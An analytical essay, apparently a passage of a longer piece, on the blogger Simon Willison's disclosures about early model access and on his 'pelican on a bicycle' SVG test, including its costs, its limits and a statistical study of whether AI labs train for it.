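The bluntest accusation against Willison is that he praises models so that companies will keep inviting him. Commenters on Hacker News made it against him by name. Under the GPT-5 article, a user called slagsnag told him to "Shill harder, Simon!" or OpenAI might not ask him back, and moralestapia called him "compromised". The first comment surprised Willison, because he had just written that language models used to be terrible at checking spelling and could now just about do it.

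Birchtree makes a more persuasive argument about Theo Browne, another of the five developers at OpenAI's event. Browne loved GPT-5, and many people who hated it called him a shill. He responded that the released model was different from the one he had tested, and that taking part in the event had not affected his opinion. Birchtree accepts that Browne was sincere but doubts he could know whether the event had affected him, since early access and a place in the marketing are likely to make someone who already likes a model like it more. The post does not mention Willison, but he was at the same event, so the argument applies to him too. Disclosing the event doesn't solve the problem, because readers still can't tell how much it affected him.

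Readers can check whether Willison reports faults in models he has received early. Google gave him a few days with Gemini 3 Pro before its release on 18 November 2025. In *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription*, Willison (2025) relayed Google's benchmark scores and said he was waiting for independent confirmation but had no reason to doubt them. He then asked the model to transcribe a city council meeting of three hours and 33 minutes. The first attempt failed with an error, and he had to compress the audio file and try again.

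The second attempt cost $1.42 and produced a transcript with the wrong times. Gemini put the end of the meeting at one hour and four minutes, but the meeting lasted three and a half hours. It also shortened the mayor's closing words. Willison said he was disappointed because the wrong times made it harder to check the transcript against the recording.

Willison could have been harsher about Gemini's answer. He had asked for the full transcript of the meeting, which would run to some 30,000 words at an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute. Gemini returned 7,870 tokens, or perhaps 6,000 words. Willison called the result a "summarized transcript", but he never said how much was missing.

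Willison began publishing a list of his financial interests in June 2025, six weeks before GPT-5 came out. In a note announcing it, Willison (2025) called his credibility one of his most valuable assets. On his *About me* page, he states that nobody pays him to write about particular topics and that he has not accepted payments from companies that sell language models, except payment for his time at the GPT-5 event. OpenAI did not ask for any control over what he wrote afterwards, apart from the embargo. He accepts previews from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, often under a non-disclosure agreement and often with free API credits and invitations to events.

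Since February 2026 he has also sold weekly sponsorships, which appear as a text banner on his blog and a message at the top of his newsletter. He says sponsors have no influence over what he writes. The page does not name the sponsors, but if his statement about payments is up to date, none of them sells language models.

Willison's disclosures are spread across several places. His "disclosures" tag is meant to collect posts connected with anything of value he has received, and in its six entries he openly discloses such things as flights and hotel rooms from Microsoft and a computer from NVIDIA. But the tag does not include his articles on Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, where he mentions the previews only in the text. At the end of December 2025, in a passage about subscription prices, he wrote that he was still using up a free Claude allowance that Anthropic had given him for previewing a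 model he did not name.

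## How the posts became a reference point, and what the pelican test measures

A company that shows Willison a model early reaches a lot of programmers. Refactoring English's *The Most Popular Blogs of Hacker News in 2025* ranks him first among individual bloggers on the forum for the third year in a row. Willison (2026), in *The most popular blogs of Hacker News in 2025*, noted that he was also third for all time, behind Paul Graham, who created Hacker News, and the security journalist Brian Krebs. Two separate counts for 2025 give Willison nearly twice as many points as anyone else. In a forum post, *Top personal blogs on Hacker News in 2025, by points*, thundergolfer gave Willison's site 21,015 points and the next blog, Sean Goedecke's, 11,243. Refactoring English puts Jeff Geerling second, with 10,813.

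Those points cover everything he published, which in 2025 came to more than 1,000 posts, 118 of them full articles. Some of the most popular had nothing to do with a launch, including a quotation from a TikTok video about Microsoft putting Copilot in Excel. The ranking therefore shows that programmers read Willison, but not how many come for the launch-day posts. According to Refactoring English, they trust him because he tries every company's tools and "isn't selling you anything", though he began selling sponsorships about a month later.

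Some writers rely on Willison's judgement of models. In *November Inflection*, the software author Martin Fowler (2026) quotes him on the coding models of late 2025 and puts the quotation ahead of any other evidence. Fowler also places GPT-5.2 in November, as Willison's January note had done, and may have picked up the date along with the quotation. Willison wrote that note six weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, so Fowler was relying on a considered view rather than a first impression.

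Others run their own tests in response to a post. Shimin was already disappointed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 when Willison reported that a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba had drawn a better pelican. In *Opus 4.7 isn't dumb, it's just lazy*, Shimin gave the prompt to both models and to the older Opus 4.6, and also thought Qwen's drawing was the best.

The prompt is famous well beyond the blog. Google showed a pelican on a bicycle in its I/O keynote of 20 May 2025. Willison (2025) credited it to Alexander Chen, who had written the animation code with Gemini's help. In February 2026 Google's Jeff Dean promoted Gemini 3.1 Pro with a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, followed by a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe in a tiny car. In September Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT-6 Astra for developers*, spotted a pelican 1 minute 59 seconds into OpenAI's launch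 video. In November Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared a game built by Gemini 4 Carbon in which the player rides around the company's campus as a pelican on a bicycle.

Those appearances are jokes for people who already know the prompt, and none depends on what Willison thought of the model. The same is true of the pelican in an October 2026 music video by the Dutch rock band De Staat. Claire Vo, one of the developers at OpenAI's GPT-5 event, came across a stranger use of the prompt when she found that many of the people abusing free trials of her product were asking it for pelicans. Willison guessed that they were resellers trying to find out which model the product used, because each family of models has a recognisable drawing style. He had used the prompt himself to try to identify unnamed preview models.

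Hacker News readers now expect the pelican. Willison (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that people ask where it is whenever he is late. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Willison posted its pelicans as simonw, and a reader called mrandish wrote of always checking the thread for them and expecting to be sad the day they weren't there.

### A joke that worked for about a year

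Willison (2024) introduced the test in *Pelicans on a bicycle* on 25 October 2024, with drawings from 16 models. He chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that there were no SVG files of pelicans on bicycles "floating around (yet)" for a model to have learned from. The second reason made the test informative, but each drawing he published weakened it a little by adding an example that later models could learn from.

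By June 2025 Willison had enough drawings to build a conference talk around them. AI Engineer's *What Pelicans on Bicycles Reveal About LLM Progress* describes how he ranked about 30 of them. He had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini pick the better drawing in each of 500 pairs, then turned the results into chess-style ratings. The judging cost 18 cents. Each drawing appeared in about 33 pairs, which is plenty to rank the drawings but much less reliable for ranking the models, because a model that happened to produce a poor drawing was judged on that same drawing every time.

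Willison later wrote that, for the first year, the quality of the pelicans had a "surprising correlation" with how good the models were. He gave no figure for the correlation, so this is his impression from looking at many pelicans.

In April 2026, Willison began warning readers against relying on the pelican test. He addressed his post on the Qwen and Opus 4.7 drawings to anyone who had been "(inadvisably)" taking the test seriously (Willison, 2026). The Qwen model, a 20.9GB file running on his own computer, beat Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released that day. In May he told a conference that the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

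Willison's fullest account of what the pelican test measures is in his Kimi K3 post of 16 July. He wrote that the link between a model's pelicans and its quality was now "mostly severed", citing GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights. It drew better pelicans than Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although he did not think it was as good a model as Fable. He told readers, "So don't go using pelicans to compare models!" He has mostly kept to this since, though in September he remarked that Fable 5.1's best pelican had less flair than one from Gemini 3.7 Flash.

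### What a single drawing can still show

Willison kept running the test, and his Kimi K3 post lists what he still gets out of it. Drawing a pelican proves he has the model working and gives a rough idea of its cost and how much it reasons. It confirms that the model can write valid SVG and has some grasp of geometry, a check he finds more useful for small models on a laptop than for large ones. The test also lets him compare releases within one model family, and it gives him something to share.

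The drawing from Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good example of the cost estimate. The model charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and used 95 tokens of input and 16,658 of output:

16,658 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.2499

95 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $0.0003

The pelican drawing cost about 25 cents, of which roughly 20 cents went to 13,241 reasoning tokens and 5 cents to the picture. At the time, Kimi K3 had only one reasoning effort, max, so users could not lower it.

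The input count was also odd, since OpenAI's models count the same prompt as 10 tokens. Willison sent Kimi the word "hi", which came to 86 tokens, and concluded that Moonshot might be adding a hidden system prompt of about 85 tokens to every request. That would leave 10 for the pelican prompt, matching OpenAI's count. The model refused to reveal any such text, so this remains a guess, though he could make it within minutes of trying the model.

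Comparing reasoning efforts can be more revealing still. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, published these figures on 1 September:

| Effort | Output tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 1,998 | 24 seconds | 10 cents |
| medium | 1,977 | 23 seconds | 10 cents |
| high | 2,612 | 30 seconds | 13 cents |
| xhigh | 36,767 | 7 min 51 s | $1.83 |
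| max | 65,927 | 13 min 54 s | $3.30 |

The first three settings cost almost the same, but the next costs 14 times as much, which is useful for a developer choosing a setting to know. Fable 5 had the same price per token, but its max-effort pelican used only 14,430 tokens and cost 72 cents. Fable 5.2 later used its entire 128,000-token limit without finishing a drawing. With one run per model, this could partly be luck, but the increase is steep enough to be worth checking on real work.

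The pictures reflect the effort setting less reliably. When Willison tried all six settings of Meta's small model Muse Ember in November, the high setting failed to return a complete image, and the other images did not improve steadily as effort increased. Mistral Large 4 used 2,717 tokens with reasoning set to "high" and 3,275 with it off.

### Long tasks and the Yonkers robot

Willison's main objection to his own test is that it doesn't measure how reliably a model uses tools over a long conversation, which he thinks matters most in current models. A coding agent may run and correct its code dozens of times, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The pelican test requires only one answer, so a model that loses track after an hour's work can still draw a good pelican.

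In *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, Glaser tried to fill the gap by having models revise their drawings over several rounds. GPT-5.1 added spokes and clouds over three rounds, but its drawing improved little. Claude Opus 4.1 added a bicycle chain and improved the pelican's proportions over four rounds. This tests whether a model can improve its own work, but the task is still short.

The Yonkers robot prompt that Willison first tried on Claude Fable 5.2 is closer to what he had in mind. It specifies three.js, a JavaScript library for 3D graphics, and map data from OpenStreetMap. The model has to obtain the data, turn it into a city, animate a robot made from part of that city and deliver a working web page. Willison ran it in coding agents, using Google's Antigravity for the Gemini models and OpenAI's Codex for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

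Willison marked both GPT-6.2 models down because they didn't turn Yonkers into a convincing enough robot. He preferred Gemini 4 Carbon, although it needed a second prompt to put everything into a single file. He posted Gemini 4 Neon's result without a verdict.

The new prompt also has problems as a way to compare models. Fable ran at medium effort and the GPT-6.2 models at "Ultra", and the agent software differed by company, so a better robot might be partly due to the software. Willison judges the finished animation by eye and doesn't report how many steps a model took or how many errors it had to recover from, although long tasks usually go wrong in those intermediate steps. He has now published the prompt several times, so the worry that companies train for the pelican test also applies to the Yonkers prompt.

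### Do companies train for pelicans?

That worry comes up almost every time he posts a drawing. Under his Fable 5 comment, sempron64 complained that all the leading models drew similar pelicans, down to the colour of the bicycle, and thought the test was too deeply embedded in the training data. Another reader, stratos123, doubted this because most models still got the drawing wrong.

Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a company that did this would get caught. If a model ever produced an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would test it on other creatures and vehicles, and a sudden drop in quality would reveal the training. He added that any such training was going badly, since the best pelicans still looked "laughably awful". He quoted a denial from OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin: "we do not hill climb on svg art". He also claimed that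 his long-term plan was for several companies to waste vast resources on cheating until he got a good pelican.

The argument works against a company that trains only on pelicans, but a company could cheat more effectively by training on many animals and vehicles. Dean's video, which includes a frog and a giraffe, shows that Google at least had thought beyond the pelican. The argument also depends on someone checking, and Willison did some of this. After a reader hinted that GLM-5.1 had trained for the test, he asked it for an opossum on an e-scooter and got a drawing he liked better than any other model's attempt. When he saw signs in Claude Haiku 5.5's reasoning that the model recognised the benchmark, he published its drawing of an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars. But these were single drawings, and he had no systematic comparison.

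Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, supplied one on 18 July. (The title adapts "benchmaxxing", slang for tuning a model to score well on popular tests.) Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, worded almost exactly like Willison's, and ran each three times on seven models:

8 × 6 × 3 × 7 = 1,008 images

GPT-5.6 Luna then rated every image from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the two fitted together. On average, pelicans came sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 pairs.

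A low rank doesn't settle the matter, because pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw and training might have lifted them from an even lower place. So Castillo fitted a statistical model that splits each score into parts:

score = the company's general level + the difficulty of the pair + the company's extra on pelicans + its extra on bicycles + its extra on that exact pair

A company that had trained for the prompt should have a large positive extra. No company had a statistically significant extra on pelicans (the estimates ran from −0.11 to +0.14 points) or on the exact pair. The only significant result was Gemini 3.5 Flash's +0.27 on bicycles. Castillo made 21 estimates, three for each of seven models, so about one would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

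Castillo also checked whether the scene looked memorised. Pelicans on bicycles were the only pair to face right in all 21 images, but antelopes on scooters faced right in 20 of 21, and 60% of all the images faced right. Scenery recurred in other pairs too, such as the sun in every image of a flamingo in a boat.

Willison (2026) acknowledged, in a link post also called *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, that this is much better evidence than anything he had gathered. It still leaves a good deal of room for cheating, because the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way on a five-point scale and could have hidden a modest boost. The largest extra on the exact pair, +0.35, belonged to GLM-5.2, the model Willison had just used to show that pelicans no longer tracked quality. That is well within chance, but it would be the first result to recheck with a bigger budget than Castillo's $80.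 All the scores came from one AI judge, and Castillo did not check whether it would give the same image the same score twice.

The method also compares each company with the average of the seven. If all seven had trained for pelicans on bicycles to the same extent, the calculation would attribute the improvement to the pair being easier to draw. The poor ranking of 42nd is the main evidence against such training. Castillo tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra rather than the more expensive Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose drawings get more attention.

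Castillo's best guess is that companies train on SVG in general, which would improve all 48 pairs together, so the experiment could not detect it. In October Willison described Google as the only company whose staff he knew had invested in SVG specifically. People want models that can draw diagrams and icons, so general SVG training isn't cheating. But it could explain why the pelican stopped tracking model quality, since a good drawing may now mean only that a company worked on drawings.

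### Errors in quick, single runs

Even if companies are honest, one drawing is a small sample. In July, the first pelican Willison got from Claude Opus 5 had no wheels on its bicycle. He tried again, got a better one and reported both attempts in a single sentence of *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (Willison, 2026). If he had stopped after the first, readers would have seen Anthropic's new model fail at something that much weaker models could do. Castillo reduces this risk somewhat by running each prompt three times.

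Sometimes an apparent model error is the tester's mistake. On 13 August, Willison (2026) wrote in *llm-gemini 0.33* that a drawing by Gemini 3.7 Flash displayed incorrectly in Chrome and Firefox because the model had produced invalid SVG. The next day he added a correction calling this claim "entirely incorrect". The SVG was fine, and the glitch came from a bug in his own rendering tool, which he fixed. Readers who saw only the first version were misinformed about the model.

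Willison still recommends comparing models within a family, but in November a mistake affected one of his own comparisons. He had called the gap in quality between Gemini 4 Hydrogen and the larger models in its family "quite stark". He then discovered that he had missed Hydrogen's highest reasoning effort when he added the model to his plugin. At that setting, it drew a pelican he considered competitive with Neon's. The cost rose from 3.99 cents to 23.61 cents, which made Hydrogen look like less of a bargain, since Neon's drawing at high effort had cost him 14.55 cents.

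### The complaint about clutter

Some Hacker News readers want the pelicans to stop, whether or not they measure anything. Under the Fable 5 comment, purple-leafy asked, "Do we need a pelican every single time a model is released?" and called the habit a "site funnel", a way of drawing visitors to Willison's blog. Another reader, refulgentis, objected that the replies never contained anything about the model. Willison answered "It's funny" when yreg asked what was interesting about the test and why it was always at the top.

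The complaint is partly fair. Most of the replies in that discussion are jokes or arguments about whether the test is any good, and the links do lead to his own site and tools. But on the model's first day, his comment also gave the price of a Fable 5 drawing as 9.67 cents at low effort and 72.175 cents at max effort. Readers who opened the drawings noticed that at max effort the pelican finally had a leg on each side of the frame and the bicycle had a chain.
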